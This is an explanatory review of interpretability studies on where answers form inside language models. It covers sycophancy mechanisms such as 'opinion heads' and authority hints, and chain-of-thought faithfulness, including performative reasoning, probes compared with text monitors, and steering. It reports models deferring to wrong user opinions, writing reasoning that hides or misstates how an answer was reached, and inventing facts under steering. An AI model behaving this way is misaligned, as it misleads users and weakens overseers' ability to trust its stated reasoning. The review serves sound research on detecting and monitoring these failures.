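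A guess among equal options can settle early or late depending on the rule used to define settling. If all four letters stay close to 25%, a tiny change in the last layer can put a new one on top. Under a rule that follows the top-ranked token, the guess would then settle only at that layer, possibly later than an answer the model had worked out. Under a divergence threshold, the change would be too small to count, so the guess could settle earlier.

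Settling depth is also hard to interpret when the model writes out a multi-step solution. In the response that Chen and colleagues used to illustrate the DTR, "(D)" settled in deep layers even though the model had already written out the calculation. Its late settling can't show that the model solved the problem during that forward pass, because the model may have been matching the result to an option.

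Shuffling the options tests for option bias more directly. Mishra and colleagues swapped the order of a harmful choice and an honest one in a prompt. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful choice in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The swap exposed the bias without examining the model's layers, but it can't distinguish a memorised answer from a worked-out one, because in both cases the model would choose the same content under its new letter.

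## Does sycophancy appear as an early answer or a late change?

A model that defers to a user's opinion could often have found a different answer by itself. The opinion might supply an answer before the model has worked on the question, or the model might reach its own answer first and drop it in later layers. On the stone question, the logit lens would show D leading from an early layer in the first case, and D overtaking C in later layers in the second.

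### Where the idea of an override came from

The second account goes back to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied false examples rather than opinions. The researchers gave models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. A simplified prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet.

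"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to read a label from each layer of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Accuracy was about the same with true and false examples in the prompt until layer 13 or 14, when the two curves separated. They separated at the same depth on all but two of the datasets. With false examples, stopping after layer 16 gave higher accuracy than running the full model on all but one dataset, and it raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%.

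Most of the damage came from attention. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. Switching off only the late heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items from the same class and make those labels more likely. They chose five such heads using only the toy task, yet removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples across 14 datasets.

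The override was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing the later layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%. Stopping early also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so a late drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the prompt misled the model.

When the labels "Positive" and "Negative" became "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance. Most sycophancy experiments use multiple-choice letters, which mean nothing until the model has matched them to the options, so in those experiments there may be no early answer for an opinion to override.

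### An opinion that stops the right answer from forming

*When Truth Is Overridden* applied the logit lens to user opinions. The 63.7% average agreement with wrong opinions covers a wide range, from 46.6% to 95.1% across the seven models. To follow the answer through the layers, Wang, Li and colleagues rescaled the scores of the four letters at each layer:

$$\text{rescaled score of } x = \frac{s_x - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

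Here $s_x$ is the score of letter $x$, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four scores, so the top-scoring letter gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct letter nor the user's letter had a clear advantage, with or without an opinion in the prompt. The curves separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct letter scored higher if the prompt contained no opinion and the user's letter scored higher if it did.

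The researchers report that the model never forms a strong preference for the correct answer when the user has stated an opinion. This result doesn't fit their description of sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge. The rescaling makes the result more convincing because it exaggerates small differences. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same result as scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30, so even a slight but consistent early lean towards the correct letter should have been visible.

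In their patching experiment, copying the state from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last before the output layer, so the experiment can't show where the opinion took effect.

### The opinion arrives first

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used patching to locate that point. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, leaving out subjects that mostly need multi-step calculation. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option.

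Each question appeared in three versions. The plain run had no user opinion, and the opinion run included a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped run also had no opinion, but the correct option and a wrong one exchanged letters. If the correct answer, helium, was option D in the plain run, it might be option B in the swapped run. A model that answers B has then deferred to the user in the opinion run but chosen the correct answer in the swapped run. Comparing these two runs separates the effect of an opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter.

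The researchers copied the state at the last position of the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer came back:

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the score of the plain run's letter minus the score of the other run's letter, and "target" means the run that receives the copied state. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after the swap, the result is 0.5, so the swap has restored half of the lost preference.

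In Llama, copying the state into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect jumped, so the last position evidently held no usable answer before then. Copying the state into the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last position several layers before the answer did.

The logit lens, which can only detect information that already resembles an output, showed no early difference between the plain run and the opinion run. All four letters stayed near 25% in both until layer 16. After that, the correct letter rose in the plain run and the user's letter rose in the opinion run. The answer became readable after layer 16 in Llama, layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma, which has 42 layers.

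At least in these models, the cue acts early but the answer it produces settles at the usual depth, so sycophancy is neither an early answer nor a late change of answer. On the stone question, a sycophantic D and an honest C would both appear at about layer 17 of Llama, so settling depth would hardly distinguish them.

### The heads that carry it

Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the swaps on Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, one at a time, and found two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, and the sizes of the two effects had a correlation of 0.85. These heads seem to fetch whichever answer the model is about to give. A few earlier heads had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion.

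Replacing the outputs of four of these "opinion heads" with their outputs from the plain run reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. (It started at 100% because of how the researchers selected the questions.) The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where replacing the outputs of ten heads left sycophancy at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Setting a head's output to zero is a cruder test because it also removes anything else the head does. In Llama, zeroing one head raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points, while zeroing any single head never lowered accuracy in the plain run by more than 6 points.

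The opinion heads do more than copy an answer letter. In Llama, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same in each of three variations: when the questions had free-form answers, when the user contradicted the model in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

Another experiment tested whether these heads carry the suggested answer itself or only a pointer to it. The researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the output contained the answer, the model should have become more likely to give that answer to the second question. The late heads had this effect, but the opinion heads had only about a fifth as much. This suggests that the opinion heads mostly carry something like "the option the user named", and that later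 layers look up that option.

Llama already had both groups of heads before it was trained as a chat assistant. That training barely changed the late heads but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the patching scale.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also apply pressure without naming an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues had the user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, too few cases to study.

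This kind of pressure worked largely through different heads. Only four of Llama's ten most influential heads were the same as when the user named an option. After the user's challenge, several of the other six carried the model's original, correct answer, and replacing their outputs with earlier ones helped restore that answer. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the original answer.

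This is the closest thing to an override in their results, since the model had a correct answer and then dropped it. But the model had already written that answer in the conversation, so this was not a case of an answer forming in the middle layers and disappearing in later layers. A monitor that looked only for the opinion heads would probably miss many of these cases.

### Does the model register the error?

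A model could register that the user is wrong even if it never prefers the right answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that this happens. The study used prompts in which the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" It ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they responded to wrong and right opinions, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user opinion. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

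In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so they seem to help the model disagree. Silencing the opinion heads reduced sycophancy, which looks like the opposite result. The difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their heads. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which cancels out the model's response to opinions in general. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared an opinion with no opinion, which isolates that response.

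The claim that the models "know" is harder to support. If Gemma-2-2B used the shared heads to detect falsehoods, silencing them should also have made it worse at judging whether statements are true, but its accuracy went from 69% to 70%. Either the model has other ways to detect a falsehood or these heads do something else. Silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy in Gemma but lowered it by 61 points in Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong opinion before the heads were silenced. The experiments show that many models carry information about the user's error, but the role of that information differs between models.

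### Does the override disappear in larger models?

Pandey also tested whether late layers override an earlier judgement. At each layer, Pandey measured the logit lens preference for disagreeing with a wrong opinion, then subtracted its average over runs where the model gave in from its average over runs where it resisted. A gap that peaks partway through the layers and then shrinks would suggest an override.

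| Model | Largest gap | Layer of the largest gap | Gap at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 |

The gap shrinks in the two small models but grows up to the last layer in the large one. Pandey attributes this to larger models spreading the override over many components, so that no single layer shows it.

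The evidence for an override in the small models is indirect. A gap of 20 could mean that the model leaned towards disagreeing by 10 when it resisted and towards agreeing by 10 when it gave in. It could also mean that the model leaned towards disagreeing by 25 when it resisted and by 5 when it gave in. Only the second case would involve a correct judgement that the model later dropped. In Mistral, the peak comes two layers from the end, which leaves little room for a separate override stage.

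Size may not explain the difference either. The large model comes from a different family, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also showed no early preference for the right answer in the two multiple-choice studies. Halawi and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size on the late drop in accuracy. The comparison includes only one large model and three families, so the safest conclusion is that a monitor can't rely on seeing an override.

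### Does it matter who holds the opinion?

Wang, Li and colleagues found little evidence that models defer to authority. When users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before giving an opinion, the sycophancy rate varied by no more than 4.4 points in any model. Whether the opinion was in the first or third person mattered more, as "I believe" produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than "They believe".

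*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the opposite with medical exam questions. A hint attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The models chose the wrong answer more often as the rank increased. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

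Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict. Their prompts differed in order. Wang, Li and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after the options, and neither study varied the order. In the first study's main test, users also described their own expertise, while the prompts in the second study reported what someone else thought. But when Wang, Li and colleagues reworded the expert's opinion in the third person and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, sycophancy fell, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the physician's strong influence.

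Authority doesn't seem to change the layer at which an answer appears. Joswin and colleagues found that the physician's answer stays ahead of the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama and layer 28 onward in Gemma. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that answers first become readable at the same layers in those models. Hints from lower-ranking people had a weaker effect at the same depth.

Joswin and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as the erasure of a correct answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without hints, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma gave in, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Because 5% is far below the 25% expected from chance, the probes must have been picking another letter, presumably the hinted one. They may have learned to read the letter the model is about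 to give rather than the correct one, since the two usually match in runs without hints. The result also covers only the last position, so the correct answer may still have been available elsewhere in the text.

### Sycophancy over a page of reasoning

In all these experiments, the models answered without reasoning first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. It counts a response as sycophantic only if the model switched from its own earlier answer to the suggested one. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses on factual and mathematical questions that the models had answered correctly without a suggestion.

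| Model | User's opinion, direct answer | User's opinion, with reasoning | Professor's opinion, direct answer | Professor's opinion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |

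Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all objective questions that included a user's opinion, reasoning corrected 49 of Claude's sycophantic answers and introduced 159 new ones. For Qwen, it corrected 332 and introduced 26. The professor usually had more influence than the user, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two had equal influence on direct answers and the professor had less after reasoning.

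Some of the apparent resistance to sycophancy came from models choosing a third option instead of their original answer. When the prompt included a user's opinion, the share of Llama's answers that matched neither its original choice nor the user's suggestion rose from 4.2% without reasoning to 30.6% with it. Gemma's share rose from 5.7% to 25.6%.

For the three open models, Feng and colleagues also tracked the preference as the reasoning went on. They divided each chain of thought into ten parts, made the model answer after each part, and used the tuned lens to compare two letters:

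$$\Delta L = \text{score of the original answer} - \text{score of the suggested answer}$$

The final layers favoured the suggestion before the model had written anything. The instruction to think step by step weakened this preference even before the reasoning began. After that, the preference moved away from the suggestion in responses where reasoning corrected the answer, and towards it in responses where reasoning introduced sycophancy. It stayed steady where the model resisted the suggestion throughout.

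Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. Some of the change they measured follows from how they sorted the responses. A "corrected" response is one that was sycophantic without reasoning but not with it, so its preference almost has to move away from the suggestion. Responses that were sycophantic both times are more informative because their definition doesn't require a change, and their lean towards the suggestion grew as the text went on. The curves are also averages, so they would look gradual even if each response switched suddenly at a different point.

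The text often gave little sign of the change. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the model usually didn't mention the suggestion. When it ended in a sycophantic answer to an objective question, the most common flaw was a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B was asked about the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes. It correctly reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high. This change comes late in the text, and a careful reader could catch it without examining the model's layers.

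### Which signal is worth reading?

Settling depth is a poor indicator of sycophancy. In the three models where researchers compared them directly, sycophantic and honest answers became readable at about the same layer. A finer measure might show a small difference, but it would have to stand out from the ordinary variation between questions.

An override pattern would be more distinctive if it appeared reliably. The best evidence for it comes from older models given false examples, and the pattern is weak or absent in most studies of opinions. It can also appear without social pressure, since the middle layers of some models favour a tempting wrong answer before later layers shift to the correct one.

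Reading the opinion signal directly has the best causal support, because replacing the outputs of a few heads removes most of the sycophancy, but it is still far from a working detector. Chen, Ying and colleagues studied only questions on which the model gave in, so their results don't show whether the opinion heads are less active when the model registers an opinion but doesn't follow it. The heads presumably respond to correct opinions too. A detector would need to separate all these cases, and someone would have to find the right heads in each new model.

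The signal may also be hard to capture with a single pattern across questions. Joswin and colleagues took the difference between a model's state with the physician's hint and its state without one. Adding this difference to the same question's unhinted state produced the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of cases. Adding the average difference over all questions worked in at most 7% of cases, no better than adding a random vector. This fits the idea that the model stores a pointer to an option in a particular prompt rather than a general instruction to agree.

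Pandey's error signal could help detect sycophancy, since agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. A probe trained on wrong and right user opinions also separated false statements from true ones, with scores of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey estimates that a monitor in real use would need a score of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

When the user has stated an opinion outright, a simpler test is to delete that sentence and ask the question again. Reading the heads would be more useful when the pressure is harder to remove, such as a preference implied over a long conversation, but Chen, Ying and colleagues did not test whether the same heads respond to that.

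## If the final answer can be read early in a chain of thought, has the model already decided?

Feng and colleagues tracked a user's suggestion through a chain of thought by making the model answer at intervals. Other researchers have used similar methods on ordinary questions with no suggestion or hint, and often find the final answer long before the model states it. Whether this suggests that the model decided early and wrote the rest for show depends on which sense of "decided" is meant. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about the falling stone and then answers C.

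- **Readable:** the answer is readable after sentence 3 if a probe can predict C from the hidden states up to that point.
- **Committed:** the model is committed after sentence 3 if it answers C when forced to answer there, and again after every later sentence.
- **Causally fixed:** the answer is causally fixed after sentence 3 if changing the rest of the text would not change it. To test this, a researcher could replace sentence 4 with a mistake, let the model continue, and see whether it still answers C.

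If $a_s$ is the answer the model gives when stopped after sentence $s$, and $A$ is its final answer, the commitment point is

$$t^* = \min\{t : a_s = A \ \text{for all} \ s \ge t\}$$

Researchers can find this point only in hindsight, because at sentence 3 nobody knows whether sentence 7 will change the answer.

### Cutting the chain short

Early answering was one of several tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, with an average of four sentences. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked for an answer, and compared it with the answer after the full chain. If $m(x)$ is the share of answers that match after a fraction $x$ of the text, their summary score is the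 area over the curve:

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - m(x)\big)\,dx$$

A score of zero means the text never changed the answer. A second test was to insert a mistaken sentence and let the model continue from there. The table gives the results for five of the eight tests.

| Test | AOC, cutting the chain | AOC, adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
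| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the two science tests, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on AQuA it did so more than 60% of the time. The model could already answer 96% of the easy science questions without reasoning, so there was little left for reasoning to change. On LogiQA, unusually, reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a late commitment point doesn't mean that the reasoning was good.

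On all eight tests, adding a mistake to the chain of thought changed more answers than cutting the chain short did. So a mistake in the reasoning could still change some answers that had looked settled when the chain was cut. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation, since the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, especially when the problem was easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that all these models came from one proprietary family.

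Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it after settling on a conclusion, but they don't treat it as necessarily unfaithful. A model could reach answer C in one forward pass by using the inverse square root of gravity, then describe exactly that calculation.

### A probe, a forced answer and a monitor

Modern reasoning models write far more than four sentences, so there is more text in which to look for an early answer. In their study of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain:

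1. An attention probe reads the hidden states of every token so far at one layer, learns how much weight to give each token, and predicts A, B, C or D.
2. A forced answer comes from the model itself, which has to choose a letter immediately.
3. A monitor, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and reports which answer the model has settled on, or "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

The probe's performance depends on weighting across tokens. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer throughout a long text.

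On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were much more accurate than the monitor from the start. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is internally confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose through the text and took the difference between the monitor and each of the other two.

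| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe and the monitor end at about the same accuracy, this "performativity rate" roughly equals the probe's initial lead, so DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.417 on MMLU would mean a lead of about 42 percentage points. A rate near zero means that the two improved at the same pace. This happened for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, where the model seems to have needed its reasoning. The contrast between the benchmarks is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate on GPQA Diamond was about half its rate on MMLU.

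The rate misses any constant gap between the probe and the monitor, so it would also be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout. A high rate also doesn't show that the text is misleading. The monitor can report an answer only once the text points to one, so it will always lag when a model reviews all four options before choosing.

A forced answer also shows only what the model can produce at that moment. The model may finish the computation while answering, or it may guess a letter that happens to match its final answer.

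The comparison of model sizes covered DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and four smaller models trained to imitate it. On MMLU, the probe on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the text. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results to one another, and the probe on DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately. This fits the earlier finding that larger models rely less on their reasoning, although the smaller models also differ from DeepSeek-R1 in architecture. However, the monitor caught up with the probe faster in DeepSeek-R1 than in the smaller models, so the text did not become uniformly less informative with size.

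### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just realised something. If they did this equally often when the answer was never in doubt, it would be a stylistic habit. Boppana and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses. They classed 215 of the 522 responses as highly confident, meaning that the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest.

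The difference suggests that these phrases carry some information about uncertainty. But it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The confident responses still contained such phrases almost half as often as the others (2.0% against 4.5%).

It is even less clear whether the model reconsiders before or after the probe's reading shifts. In its MMLU responses, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-OSS-120B tended to reconsider before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift.

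Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show that an answer the probe reads with high confidence can either persist or change. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same answer. In a question about Python code, the probe reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer, so the model had not committed to the earlier one despite the probe's high confidence.

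The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so about one in ten readings at 90% confidence should turn out wrong. Such reversals therefore don't mean the probe is faulty.

### Judgements readable before the first word

Some answers are readable before the model has written anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt for each of the two eventual answers and used the difference as a probe:

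$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probes scored at least 0.988 (0.5 is chance) on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.808 to 0.961 on sport. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, they scored 0.688 to 0.878.

The anachronism questions show how an answer can be readable without being fixed. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers each model had got right, so the models mostly didn't need their own reasoning to reach those answers. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of them in every model.

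Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Steering often reversed the answer, much more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In some cases the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it reasoned correctly and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But the steering continued through the answer itself, so it may have pushed the model towards a particular word rather than changed an earlier decision. It also had little success on the one reasoning model tested.

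In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to train linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes predicted whether the model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

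The scores fell around 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The choice the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the early choice was apparently not final. The probe may also have picked up facts about the prompt rather than a decision. For example, some prompts list no tools, and a probe could predict "no tool" from that alone.

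Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using the same difference-of-averages method. They report that this changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices.

When steering changed the model's choice, the reasoning that followed often supported the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model responded that it couldn't play music, but under steering it produced an argument that setting the volume to 100 was the right action.

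As in the study of chat models, the steering continued throughout the response. The experiment is therefore evidence that the direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. Steering at full strength changed Qwen3-4B's choice more often when the model reasoned than when it answered directly (62% against 29% in one setting). Longer text gives the steering more tokens to act on, so it may have changed the choice partly by affecting the reasoning.

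An early leaning can lead a model to defend a false answer even without a cue in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and separately asked "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The two answers contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments defended a false conclusion.

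### Arithmetic that the model works out in the text

Sports and tool choices may need only one forward pass. For a problem with several dependent steps, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a different pattern. A typical problem in their study was

$$A = 1 + B, \quad B = 2 + 3, \quad A = \,?$$

The model sees three worked examples and then writes out the steps, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the chain of thought were right about A only 17.9% of the time and about B 50.5%. During the chain, the best probes for both variables were right more than 97% of the time, and B became readable before A. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same order.

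The models seem to have calculated only the variables that the answer depended on. When the problem included a third variable that didn't affect the answer, the probe's accuracy for it never exceeded 44%.

A probe can miss information stored in a form it cannot decode, so the researchers also patched in hidden states from a run on a different problem and checked whether the model then gave that problem's answer. Swapping states in the written reasoning often changed the answer, while swapping states in the original question had little effect. The most influential states were in recent steps, such as where the model had just written B's value.

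During the patching, the researchers kept the written steps unchanged and let the model generate only the token under test, so a swap in the question couldn't affect the answer by changing what the model wrote next. The experiment shows that the answer depended on the written steps once they were there, but it doesn't rule out that the question influenced how the model wrote them.

These are artificial problems in a rigid format, and the models solved nearly all of them. Even so, the results agree with those on logical deduction and GPQA Diamond, where the answer was also harder to read at the start.

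### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

A chain of thought usually mentions several options before choosing one. Just before a model writes "it could be D", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "D". Han, Kim and Jeon argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) that a probe may be detecting this upcoming mention rather than a decision.

They tested the idea with artificial puzzles that each had several candidate answers. In each correct response that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, they found the token just before the first such mention. At that token they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

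In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for guessing.

A probe could read the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B mainly when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who saw only the last figure might wrongly conclude that the model had decided some time earlier.

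Han and colleagues checked whether their probe was too weak to detect an answer. They added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. This shows that the probe can detect some answer signals, but a natural signal could take a form that it can't detect.

They also swapped hidden states within a response, replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state just before another's. The model then switched to the second candidate's name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. The state just before a name strongly affected what the model wrote next but had little visible effect on its conclusion. This test was exploratory, and a separate attempt at steering never changed the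 answer, so it failed its own check.

The objection does not apply everywhere. Han and colleagues ran a version of the comparison on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, using an attention probe over the whole text like the one in the DeepSeek-R1 study. This time, at positions where the next option mentioned differed from the model's final answer, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The probe for the final answer beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own baseline by 23.0.

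The probe could predict the final answer even before the text had mentioned any option, scoring 40.2 points above the baseline. On questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. It was therefore detecting the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself.

The puzzle and MMLU experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so nobody can yet say which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but their probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles.

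They also failed to reproduce early readability in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning on MMLU questions, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% from always choosing the most common answer letter. By the end it was right 91.5% of the time. But this probe read only 64 tokens at a time instead of the whole text, and in the DeepSeek-R1 study, answers also became readable later in the reasoning of small models. The original result may therefore not hold for every model and probe, but this failure doesn't refute it for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

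The objection is weakest when the answer is readable from the start of the chain, because no option is about to appear in the text. It matters more when the answer suddenly becomes more readable in the middle of a chain. To interpret such a rise, a researcher would need to train a second probe to predict which option the text mentions next, and show that the final answer is still readable when the next option mentioned is a different one.

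### Why a model might keep writing after it has the answer

A model can also settle on an answer early and keep writing for reasons unrelated to hiding how it reached that answer. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards reasoning models for correct answers, so they have little incentive to be brief or to signal that they have finished. The extra text is then overthinking, which wastes computation but may not harm the answer.

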